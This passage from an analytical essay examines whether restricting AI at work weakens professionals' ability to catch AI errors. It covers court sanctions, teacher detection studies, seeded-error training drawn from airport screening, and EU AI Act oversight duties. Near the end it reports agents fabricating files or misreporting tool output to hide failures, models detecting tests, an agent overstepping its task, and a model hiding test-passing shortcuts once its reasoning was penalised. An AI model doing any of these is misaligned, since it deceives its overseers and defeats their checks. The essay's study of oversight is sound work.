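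The concentration in small firms has several possible explanations. Small firms may have fewer rules about AI, so that their lawyers use it more. Their lawyers also have fewer colleagues to check a citation, and Pfefferkorn stresses how overworked they are. The first step would be to compare the 90% with small firms' share of all court filings, which she did not do.

The firm's rules are on record in at least one case, *Johnson v. Dunn*, a lawsuit about an Alabama prison. In 2025, a lawyer at a large firm added invented citations from ChatGPT, although the firm required approval before anyone used AI for legal research. A count of failures at firms with restrictive rules would include this case, but the lawyer hid the AI use, so it is weak evidence about the lawyers at the firm who followed the rule.

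Lawyers who are allowed to use only approved AI tools still get some practice with AI failures. Commercial research tools look up real documents before they answer, but they still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article that UNC Law Library cites. Lawyers may also be less careful with these tools than with a chatbot, because they have trusted Westlaw and Lexis for their whole careers.

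Five lawyers appear in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, and courts called out one of them four times in 30 days. These repeat cases may not mean that lawyers learn nothing from the painful experience of being caught, because some of the later filings may already have been with the court when the first reprimand arrived.

### Teaching: rules for students and rules for teachers

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023. The block applied to both teachers and students, although schools could request access. In May, David Banks, then the schools chancellor, announced that he was lifting the block. Teachers had lost about four months of access at work, but they could still use ChatGPT on their own phones.

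The latest bans apply to students. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that New York and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, announced bans in September 2026. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles declared a moratorium for students of all ages. Teachers in either city can still use AI heavily, so treating these districts as places where the profession is under a ban would measure students' experience rather than teachers'.

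But banning students from using AI can still affect what teachers learn. If students may use AI and have to declare it, teachers see hundreds of pieces of work labelled by whether AI was used, which helps them learn to recognise AI writing. If students may not use it, some will do so anyway and hide it. Their teachers then read plenty of AI writing without knowing it, and get almost no feedback on their guesses, because they may not find out when they have accused a student wrongly and won't find out about AI use they never suspected.

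In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues showed 89 trainee teachers and 200 experienced ones a mix of essays by ChatGPT and by students. Neither group could reliably pick out the AI essays, and both were overconfident. There were some signs that the experienced teachers judged more accurately, so years of reading students' work may help.

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic test at a British university. The researchers submitted AI-written work under the names of invented students in five psychology modules, without telling the markers. The markers failed to flag 94% of the submissions, and on average gave the AI-written work higher grades than real students got. Nobody could calculate a false alarm rate, because some of the real students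 may have used AI too.

The markers were not looking for AI writing in particular, unlike people asked to sort essays in a study. Their result is therefore a better guide to ordinary work, where a professional has to notice a problem without being told to look for it. Most laboratory studies of oversight, including those with radiologists, don't test this ability because researchers tell participants that an AI is involved.

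The test measured whether teachers could tell who wrote an essay, so it doesn't show that they are poor at noticing AI failures. An essay that earns a good grade isn't a failure in that sense. For teachers, the equivalent of the clerk's problem would be an AI-written worksheet with a wrong answer in the key. There seems to be no good evidence on how often teachers catch such errors.

### Why the comparison cannot settle cause

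A comparison between professions cannot show whether early access to AI or good feedback makes people better at spotting its failures, because programmers had both. If all four professions were given the same kind of test, and programmers came first and teachers last, the ranking would match the order in which they got unrestricted use of AI (leaving radiologists aside). It would also match the quality of their feedback, since programmers can check code by running it and teachers have no equivalent test for an essay.

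The tasks also differ between professions. A programmer compares code with a requirement, a radiologist searches an image, a lawyer looks up a citation, and a teacher guesses who wrote an essay. Someone could be good at one of these tasks and poor at another after the same number of hours with AI.

People also choose their professions, and within each profession the most enthusiastic choose to use AI. Programmers were probably more comfortable with unreliable software than most teachers long before 2022. Rules are also stricter where mistakes matter more, as with the surviving Danish bans in law and financial advice. People in those jobs may check documents carefully because their work has always required it, so strict rules could accompany good checking without causing it.

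Counting recorded failures brings in another problem, because people who use AI more have more opportunities to fail. Let N be the number of pieces of work done with AI, p the share that are faulty, k the share of faults that the user catches, and r the chance that somebody else discovers a fault the user missed. Then:

recorded failures = N × p × (1 − k) × r

Suppose there are two groups of law firms. The first has used AI since 2022 and produces 10,000 AI-assisted filings. The second had a ban on AI until recently and produces 1,000. In both groups, 2% of these filings contain an invented case when drafted. Lawyers in the first group catch 90% of the invented cases before filing, while lawyers in the second catch 60%. Opponents or judges discover half of those that get through.

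| | Long-time users | Recent starters |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Filings with an invented case | 200 | 20 |
| Missed by the lawyer | 20 | 8 |
| Recorded in a court decision | 10 | 4 |

The long-time users have two and a half times as many embarrassing court decisions, although they miss only one invented case in ten and the recent starters miss four in ten. The ban meant that fewer invented cases reached the courts, but only because lawyers used AI less, and it left them worse at checking. A newspaper that had only the bottom row would conclude that the ban had worked, because that row doesn't show how well the lawyers check.

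The last term in the formula, r, also varies between professions. Opposing lawyers are paid to find each other's mistakes, but almost nobody re-marks an essay that a teacher has graded. So law would have more recorded failures than teaching even if lawyers and teachers were equally good at spotting them.

### A test within one profession

A better study would compare similar offices with different rules within the same profession. Denmark is the obvious candidate because policies varied so much between similar firms there. Federal law clerks are another option, though judges and clerks choose each other, and most clerks leave after a year or two.

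Everyone would check the same material. Some of it would contain seeded errors, which are known faults that someone places in a person's work to train or test them. The study could go like this:

1. Find offices that do the same work and had different rules in 2023 and 2024, and confirm from documents what the rules were. Ask staff confidentially how much they really used AI, at work and at home.
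2. Test everyone's domain skill on a task without AI, so that people with equal skill can be compared.
3. Give everyone the same 40 AI-written summaries, with the source documents available and a realistic time limit. Put a seeded error in 12 of them.
4. Use several kinds of error. Some should be familiar from 2023, such as invented cases, some should be typical of current models, and some should be errors that only domain skill can expose, such as a misread precedent.
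5. Calculate d′ and the criterion for each person, and record which source documents they opened.
6. Tell people which errors they missed, then repeat the test with new material a few weeks later.

The study would have to be fairly large, because people in the same office resemble each other. If each office supplies m people and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between offices, researchers have to divide the number of participants by:

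1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 30 formerly restrictive offices, 30 permissive ones, ten people in each and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 people in each group provide about as much information as 158 independent people. The study would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, but it could miss a smaller one. If people's d′ scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, a difference of that size is roughly the difference between catching 59% and 68% of the errors at a false alarm rate of 10%.

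The pattern of results would matter more than which group did better overall. If people from restrictive offices differed from the others only in their criterion, the ban would have changed how suspicious they are but not their skill. If they did worse on invented witnesses but better on misread precedents, both sides of the debate would be partly right, and whether the ban helped overall would depend on which errors are more common and more harmful. If the gap closed at the second test, after a single round of feedback, early bans would have done some damage, but an employer could repair it in a few weeks.

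Even this design would leave some doubt about cause. Cautious managers may have written stricter rules and also hired more careful people, and a test of domain skill won't fully capture that difference. A lottery would solve this problem. Court systems and large firms often introduce AI tools in stages, so they could draw lots to decide which offices go first. Researchers could test everyone with the same seeded errors six months after the first offices start, just before the last offices get the tool, and again when those last offices have had it for six months. It is too late to run this experiment for 2023, but it would show how much skill people gain from contact with today's systems and how quickly late starters catch up.

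## Rules that limit harm and still allow practice

Offices that draw a late place in such a lottery can still let their staff see AI output while they wait, as long as a rule forbids relying on it. Employers could then use at least four methods: a practice environment, permission that widens as people pass tests, seeded errors in routine work, and shared records of AI failures. Researchers have studied seeded errors far more than the other three, mostly at airports.

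### Practice without clients

A sandbox is a practice environment where staff use a real AI system on closed or invented files, and nothing they produce can reach a client or a court. A clerk could have the AI summarise a case that ended last year and check the summary against the transcript. Closed cases work well because somebody has already established what happened, so the clerk can find out which summaries were wrong. Without that check, a sandbox would give feedback as poor as everyday use does.

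*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) turns the idea into a fixed exercise for science students. Students first solve a problem alone and keep a verified copy of the answer. They then put one known fault into the material and show it to the AI, once with a neutral request and once with an instruction to look for errors. Finally, they recompute the figures to find exactly where the AI went wrong. A clerk could do the same by changing one date in an old transcript and checking whether the AI's summary mentions the contradiction.

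The main drawback of a sandbox is the staff time it takes, and it can fail simply because people stop using it. MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026) reports a two-year study of a hospital and a corporate law firm. Both set up secure sandboxes, trained their staff and encouraged them to develop AI applications for the whole organisation. The hospital now has 141 of these applications in use, while the law firm has three, and more than 80% of the law firm's participating experts dropped out.

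The researchers found no meaningful difference between the hospital and the law firm in technology, regulation or how well AI suited the work, and attributed the gap to support. The hospital kept running workshops, gave teams a shared way to evaluate AI output, and counted the experiments towards promotion. The law firm offered some training at the start and little afterwards, and many participants said their AI work didn't count in pay decisions. With only two organisations, nobody can tell which kind of support mattered, or whether hospitals and law firms differ in some other way.

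MIT Sloan Management Review similarly concludes that leaders should set guidelines that let employees experiment, based on MIT interviews with executives at 50 organisations from late 2023 to August 2024. Both MIT studies examined adoption, and neither measured whether anyone became better at catching errors. Still, the hospital's staff spent time working out what AI could and could not do reliably, so they may well have learned where it fails.

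A sandbox also can't easily teach people to stay alert, because someone who enters one to look for errors expects to find them, unlike a clerk doing routine work who expects the next summary to be fine.

### Permission that widens with test results

Staged permission lets people use AI for more important work as they get better at catching its errors. A new clerk might start in the sandbox, move on to memos that a colleague rereads in full, and use AI for draft orders only after passing a test. This limits harm because people with the least practice use AI only for low-stakes work.

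Nobody seems to have published results from such a scheme for AI, but airport security has a similar one. At many airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records how many each screener spots. European screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

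A fair test of a screener has to be long. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied how many of these inserted images it takes before a screener's score reflects skill more than luck. They analysed about 1.2 million images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images weren't too easy.

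That is enough for a first impression, but testing experts recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the person. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes k times as long, where r₁ is the old reliability and r₂ the new one:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

To get from 0.7 to 0.8, k has to be about 1.7, which means roughly 170 images. To get to 0.9 takes almost 390.

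If spotting faulty AI summaries were like spotting weapons in baggage images, a clerk would have to check about 170 faulty summaries to earn a permission. The test would also need sound summaries, because otherwise a clerk who flagged everything would pass. With equal numbers of each and five minutes per summary, it would take about 28 hours. A carefully built test could be shorter, because airport software places weapons at random and the images vary enormously in difficulty. But scores on a ten-question quiz at the end of an afternoon's course would still depend mostly on luck.

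Staged permission can also go out of date. A clerk who passed the test with last year's model hasn't shown that they can spot new kinds of failure in this year's, so the office would have to retest people after major updates. The test also differs from real work in that half its summaries are faulty, when the real figure might be one in a hundred.

### Why people miss what is rare

That last difference matters a lot. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies visual search, describes two demonstrations in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. In the first, volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-rays of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% when only 2% did, although the weapons were the same.

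The second took place in a Boston hospital. Wolfe's team slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the radiologists' normal work, one or two a week for nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. A group that read all 100 in one sitting missed 12%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people become much more reluctant to report one, but their sensitivity (d′) does not reliably change. Professionals were no less affected than beginners. So clerks who are able to recognise an invented witness can still miss one because the last few hundred summaries were fine.

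They also found that the effect is larger when people learn after every item whether they were right. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people probably learn to expect nothing. An office that compares randomly chosen summaries with their originals may therefore make clerks slower to object, because it will mostly report that the summaries were accurate.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was a short burst of trials with many targets and feedback on each answer, but it also increased false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test with newly trained airport screeners in which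 the improvement lasted into the next set of bags, where threats were rare again.

### Threat images at the airport

Baggage screeners get the same remedy throughout the day from threat images. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If so, the screener checks the scan again with the image removed, in case the bag contains a real weapon.

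Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, report that screeners at one large European airport missed about 12% of the planted threat images. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on such images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle actual prohibited items past the checkpoint, and found that the scores predicted the results.

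This shows that the images measure skill, not that they improve it. The best evidence for improvement comes from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only a tenth of the displays. Mixing 50 extra displays with a T into the 250 real ones, and showing students the T after each answer, raised the hit rate on the real displays. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less. This suggests that students became better at detecting a T and not just more willing to report one, although Becker and colleagues say false alarms were too rare to calculate d′ properly.

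They also cite research that found higher detection rates at airports that use threat images than at airports that don't. Results from US airports are classified, so outsiders can't check whether the same is true there.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found less encouraging results in breast screening, where inserting known cases worked no better than having two people read each scan. An office where a second person reads every draft, like Judge Wingate's, might therefore gain little from seeded errors, though each second reading takes time.

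### Whether the benefit extends to other threats

The benefit of practice partly extends to similar threats. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had 16 young adults look for knives in X-rays of bags. Over four sessions with the same few knives, their hit rate rose from 71% to 80%. In a fifth session with unfamiliar knives, it fell to 76%, so they kept a little over half of their gain.

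Eye-tracking showed that the gain came from people recognising the knife more often once they had looked at it. Practice did not make them more likely to look at it. Recognition was also where the Berlin students failed when they opened the right readings and saw nothing wrong.

The benefit can disappear when the other threat looks completely different. Becker and colleagues had people search for either a T or an O and varied which letter they planted. When every planted target was a T, people got no better at finding Os. When 80% of the planted targets were one letter, the hit rate for that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The hit rate for the other letter went from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not a significant change. Eye-tracking in a similar experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often. This agrees with the Berlin finding that people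 learn about the kind of failure they have experienced.

Reusing test material can make people look more skilled than they are. University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) reports that when British aviation security kept reusing the same test images, screeners' scores rose steadily because they had learned the pictures. Their scores dropped sharply when new images replaced the old ones.

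Some threats are so rare that even a large library may barely include them. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a mobile phone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at spotting the rarest items. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* taught beginners to recognise 14 kinds of permitted item, rather than threats, so that they would notice whatever didn't belong. They could then search bags effectively. A clerk could similarly tick off each sentence of a summary that the transcript supports, then look at what is left. Nobody has to predict how the AI will fail, but this check takes longer and can't reveal what the summary left out.

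### Seeding errors in office work

Seeding AI summaries means adding an error to an accurate summary, such as a witness who doesn't exist, and sending it to a clerk with the rest of the day's work. After the clerk approves or rejects it, the software reveals the error and restores the original. The restoration has to be completely reliable, because if the invented witness ended up in a real ruling, the scheme would cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

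Good planted errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten scientific papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that ordinary AI models caught them immediately, and making better ones meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Omissions also matter in legal and medical summaries. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on AI-written clinical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%, and notes that a summary containing only true statements can still reverse its source's meaning.

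Poorly made test errors teach people to spot test errors rather than real ones. In the 2022 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners judged that 34% of the planted threat images looked unrealistic in some way, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying where no terrorist would put it. In their later experiment, the effect on detection was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% if no threat had been oddly aligned with its surroundings. A fake witness carelessly written by a colleague may stand out from the AI's own prose much more than those threats stood out from their surroundings.

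Planting errors also makes the AI look less accurate than it is. Clerks who see a planted error every week may rely on the AI less, as the people Anthis and colleagues tested did, unless the office tells them how many errors it planted.

The most serious limit is that, as Gan and Gan note, seeded errors measure how well people catch the kinds of error someone thought to seed. A perfect score doesn't show that people would catch a failure mode nobody in the office has heard of. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that the leading AI developers test their own human reviewers this way, counting the planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the reviewers. It reports that no company has published such a test.

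### Shared records of AI failures

An office can only seed a failure mode it has heard about. Aviation solved a similar problem after a 1974 crash near Washington. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach, and their airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets US pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses in confidence. NASA removes the names before sharing a report, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

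The closest equivalent in law is Charlotin's database, but it is public, often names the lawyer and leaves out near misses. Even failures that get through can go unnoticed for a long time. *Flow-by-Flow* mentions a case in which invented citations got past the lawyer and the trial court, which relied on them in an order that an appeal court later threw out.

A confidential reporting system would also collect near misses, but it needs a promise like the aviation regulator's, because anyone who reports an AI failure under a ban also admits to using AI. An employer could keep the ban and still choose not to punish people who report what went wrong.

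People who read a failure report can learn that a failure mode exists, which tool and task produced it, and how someone caught it. Reports don't show how common a failure is, because nobody reports the uses that went well.

Reports also give readers a poor sense of a failure's limits. The short rules that Stringham and colleagues tested improved people's predictions in ten subjects but made them worse in four. And a report, like the warnings in Berlin, may not change what people do. Keeping the faulty output on record with its source document can partly avoid both problems, because another clerk can then check the output before reading the report.

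Records are of little use if people don't submit them or nobody reads them. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2016 that some airports had not been sending their threat-image results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software, which limited the government's use of the results in training. Officials also told GAO that they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends.

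### Five failure modes in a month

Suppose an office of 20 people wants everyone to meet five known failure modes within a month: an invented case, an invented witness, a misread precedent, a wrong date and a missing paragraph. Each person checks 10 AI outputs a day, or 200 in a month of 20 working days. If each failure mode appears in a share p of outputs, independently of the others, the earlier formula for meeting one of them becomes, for all five:

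(1 − (1 − p)^200)^5

A "1% rate" could mean that each of the five failure modes appears in 1% of outputs, which makes p 1%, or that their rates add up to 1%, which makes p 0.2%.

| Waiting for natural failures | Each failure mode at 1% | All five together at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one person meets all five in a month | 49% | 0.4% |
| People out of 20 who can expect to | About 10 | Probably none |
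| Outputs one person needs for a 95% chance | About 460 | About 2,290 |
| Working days that takes | 46 | 229 |

These figures count every failure that reaches someone, whether or not that person notices it. If people notice only one in five, the figures in the first column become those in the second, and the office could wait a year. Meanwhile, the real failures that nobody notices go out to clients.

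With seeding, each of the 20 people gets one planted example of each of the five failure modes during the month and learns about it immediately afterwards. The seeds make up 2.5% of each person's work, which is within the range that airports use. The office needs 100 seeded outputs, but it has to make only 25 if four colleagues can share each one without comparing notes. At half an hour each, these take 12.5 hours to make, or less than 40 minutes per member of staff.

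Measuring how well someone spots failures takes more seeds than showing them each failure once. At five seeds a month, collecting even the 100 results per person that gave airport scores a reliability of 0.7 would take 20 months. An office that wanted to base permissions on test results would have to do most of its testing in the sandbox and use the seeds in daily work mainly to keep people alert.

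The office might also not know its five failure modes at first. Its staff check 4,000 outputs a month in total, so even at the lower rate, all five modes will almost certainly appear among them. But if staff notice only 20% of failures, the chance that the office spots all five modes in a month is about 32%. An office that has just lifted a ban also has no earlier failures to draw on, so it would have to get its first seeds from other people's records.

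## Oversight by many professionals as AI becomes more capable

Records borrowed from another office exist only because someone there noticed a failure. The last two premises of the argument against early restriction are that what these people learned from older models still helps with newer ones, and that oversight of AI depends on many practitioners being able to spot failures.

Under distributed oversight, the people who use AI at work also check it, so clerks check summaries and programmers check code. The alternative is central testing, in which a developer or regulator tests a model on many tasks, usually before release, and fixes or blocks the failures it finds. A central team can protect millions of users at once, and a developer's own team can examine how it trained the model. But the people who write the tests don't know what the particular judge reading a summary needs.

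Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before release can't cover AI agents. Users give an agent a goal and let it choose the steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. Testing many-step behaviour also costs far more than testing single answers, and most organisations that use agents can't afford to do it thoroughly.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the report of an AI safety conference in Singapore, add that test results can differ from real-world reliability, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. They conclude that no single actor can make sure agents are reliable. This supports several layers of checking, including by developers, the companies that host the systems and the organisations that use them, but it doesn't show how much of that checking an individual clerk can do.

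### What European law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act gives individual overseers a formal role, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists as high-risk software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Some systems for the administration of justice also count, so a tool that summarises case files for a European judge might qualify, though a private lawyer's chatbot normally wouldn't.

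The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, requires the company that supplies the system to design it so that overseers can understand its limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and override or stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* then requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

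Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires anyone to test the overseers. An employer could probably meet most of the training requirement with a course that warns staff about automation bias, although a similar warning barely helped the students in Berlin.

Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, covers many more workplaces because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. Until July 2026, organisations had to take measures to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Under the new wording, they need only take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the stricter duty didn't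 suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

The same amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The table gives the dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of listed uses, such as exam scoring and recruitment (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
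| Human oversight of AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2028 |

(For some regulated products, the Commission may also limit Article 14 where the product's own safety law gives at least equal protection.)

The oversight duties have not yet begun in December 2026, so an employer that has just lifted a ban has at least a year to prepare its overseers. The literacy duty does little to prepare staff during a ban, because it covers those who deal with AI systems. A firm with a full ban therefore has almost nobody to train until the ban ends, when its staff know least about AI.

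### Five reviewers with the same gap

The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm any match made by a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The requirement doesn't apply in policing, border control, migration or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. The second check adds less if both people tend to miss the same errors.

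Suppose that each reviewer catches a share k of faults, and that one person's misses have nothing to do with another's. Then n reviewers who check the same work catch:

1 − (1 − k)^n

Five reviewers who each catch 40% therefore catch 92% between them. Now suppose that a share g of all faults is of a kind that none of them has learned to see, and that each catches a share q of the rest. Together they catch:

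(1 − g) × [1 − (1 − q)^n]

If g is 50% and q is 80%, each reviewer still averages 40%, but five of them together catch only 50%.

| Reviewers | Caught if their misses are independent | Caught if they share the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% |

An employer who tested these reviewers one at a time would see no difference between the two teams. Hiring more people like them wouldn't help the second team, but replacing one of the five with someone who catches different faults would. If the new reviewer caught 80% of the faults the others can't see and none of the faults they can, the team would catch 90% of all faults, even though the new reviewer also averages only 40%.

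In most offices, though, only one person checks each summary. That person catches 40% of faults on average in either case, so variety between offices doesn't raise the chance of catching a fault in a given summary. It does help people discover new kinds of failure. If a new kind of failure reaches readers in a hundred offices and they all have the same gap, they may all miss it. If one of them notices it, the others can learn about it, as long as that person is free to report it.

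### Whether a ban or a course creates the gap

A uniform ban on AI use could leave professionals with the same gap in their ability to spot AI failures. If a court system barred every clerk from AI for two years and then gave them all the same summarising tool, none of them would have seen such a tool invent a witness. They could all still spot a misread precedent, so the gap would be limited to failures that people catch only after experience with AI. Nobody knows what share of AI failures these are.

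Real bans are less uniform. US federal judges set their own rules, similar Danish firms chose different ones, and many people break the rules they work under. A court system like this may unintentionally end up with some clerks who read files unaided for years and others who watched AI fail. By the arithmetic above, the mix could be worth more than either group alone. But to get that benefit, clerks in different chambers would have to share what they have learned, which is hard for those who used AI secretly.

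Results from Stringham and colleagues suggest that uniform training can create a gap too. Everyone took the same lessons, and afterwards people correctly predicted how the AI would handle moral dilemmas 12% of the time instead of 64%. If people's mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of five people was right about a given dilemma would have fallen from 99% to 47%. The real fall may have been larger, because people who misapply the same lesson tend to make the same mistake.

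Article 4 allows training to vary. It directs organisations to consider what their staff already know and where they use AI, although it also directs the EU's advisory board on AI to recommend common objectives. An office could teach everyone about the few most harmful failures, then train each person on different seeded errors beyond those.

Free access to AI doesn't guarantee variety either, since millions of people use the same few chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. They also describe experienced developers who assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests. In the interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues, software practitioners understood an agent mainly through what they could see, such as its output and logs, and were much less sure what it did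 with their data. Almost a fifth of the people surveyed had used such tools for more than two years. Lifting a ban will not close this gap in understanding, because the gap comes from what the software displays.

### When an update moves the errors

Experience with one model can also mislead users when a developer replaces it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that replacing an AI with a more accurate one can make the person and the AI less accurate as a team. People learn where the old model fails and check its work there, so if the new model fails somewhere else, they check the wrong places.

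Bansal and colleagues measured how well an update fits what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model got right

Suppose an AI tool summarises 100 transcripts and gets 20 wrong, all of them long. A clerk has learned to check those 20 carefully and accept the rest, so no errors reach the judge. The developer then releases a model that gets only 10 wrong.

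| | Old model | New model, errors still in long transcripts | New model, errors now in short transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Compatibility with the old model | – | 100% | 87.5% |
| Errors that reach the judge | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the last column, the tool makes half as many errors as before and the judge sees ten more. On three classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates, and they proposed penalising a new model for errors that the old one didn't make. Their models chose from a short list of answers, so old and new versions are easy to compare case by case. It is much harder to tell whether two chatbots made the same error in summaries with different wording.

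When Potts and Sudhof gave old ChatGPT requests to more recent models, the share of answers with a failure fell from 41.7% to under 10%, though most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. The table compares their counts of particular signs of trouble in ChatGPT's original answers and in those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026.

| Sign of trouble | Original answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
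|---|---|---|
| Drifted off topic | 3.7% | 0% |
| Conversation stalled | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Answered without asking for clarification | 39.5% | 21.7% |
| Made an assumption without saying so | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Delivered more than the user asked for | 17.2% | 27.9% |

The obvious signs of AI failure have almost disappeared, so people who learned in 2023 to be careful whenever ChatGPT wandered off the subject can no longer rely on that warning. The habit of asking whether the AI has answered the right question is still useful, because unspoken assumptions fell by only about a third.

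The failure rates for the newer models may be too low. Claude Opus 4.6 judged every answer, including its own. It was far more capable than the models that wrote the original answers, but no more capable than some of the newer ones. A model that fails to detect an error when writing an answer may also fail to detect it when judging one, which would be a shared gap of the kind in the arithmetic above.

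Newer systems also fail in ways that chatbots from 2023 could not. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that call software tools that don't exist or misreport what a real tool returned, and cite a study in which training models to reason better made this more common. Other agents have hidden a failure by fabricating the file they couldn't find. An invented file resembles an invented court case, since in both the AI fills a gap with something plausible. An experienced user might see the connection, but the Berlin students didn't apply what they had learned about one kind of failure to another.

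The evidence only partly supports the fourth premise. Most of the frequent users who recognised AI writing could still do so when the model was unfamiliar, although one failed badly. Broader habits of checking seem to stay useful for longer than particular clues.

This makes old bans less damaging. If each major update makes a share u of a person's knowledge of specific failures useless, the share left after m updates is:

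(1 − u)^m

If 30% of a clerk's knowledge of AI expires with each update (u = 30%), only 24% is left after four updates. A clerk who missed two years of practice would therefore have missed mostly knowledge that has since expired. Clerks with early practice also have to keep using AI to stay current, so a ban today would reduce their ability to spot AI failures more than one that ended in 2024.

### Work that is too long or too hard to check

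Professionals with up-to-date knowledge of AI failures can still check only as much work as time allows. Suppose an agent takes 400 steps to prepare a file overnight, one of them is wrong, and a clerk has an hour to review them at two minutes each. The clerk can check 30 steps. If they choose at random, they have a 7.5% chance of checking the wrong step. If experience makes them four times as likely to pick it, the chance rises to 30%, but they would still miss the error most of the time.

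Mitchell and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce each overseer's workload. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, software could check whatever needs no judgement, and several people could share the oversight of a long task. The first two would help a new clerk as much as an experienced one.

Other work is too hard for the checker, however much time they have. Experience with AI may lead a clerk to examine the right passage in an expert's report, but the clerk can't check it without understanding the statistics. According to Mitchell and colleagues, even experts rely too much on AI just outside their own field, such as when a seasoned developer works in an unfamiliar programming language. Experience may still teach people when to pass the work to someone else, though these studies didn't measure that.

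People also approve actions they could have stopped. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overstepping than either approving each action or having an AI model review it.

### Shortcuts that the model doesn't mention

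Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and practitioners read it to follow what an agent is doing. This reasoning is a natural place to look for problems because it sometimes contains an explicit plan to take a shortcut, such as passing a test without doing the work.

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

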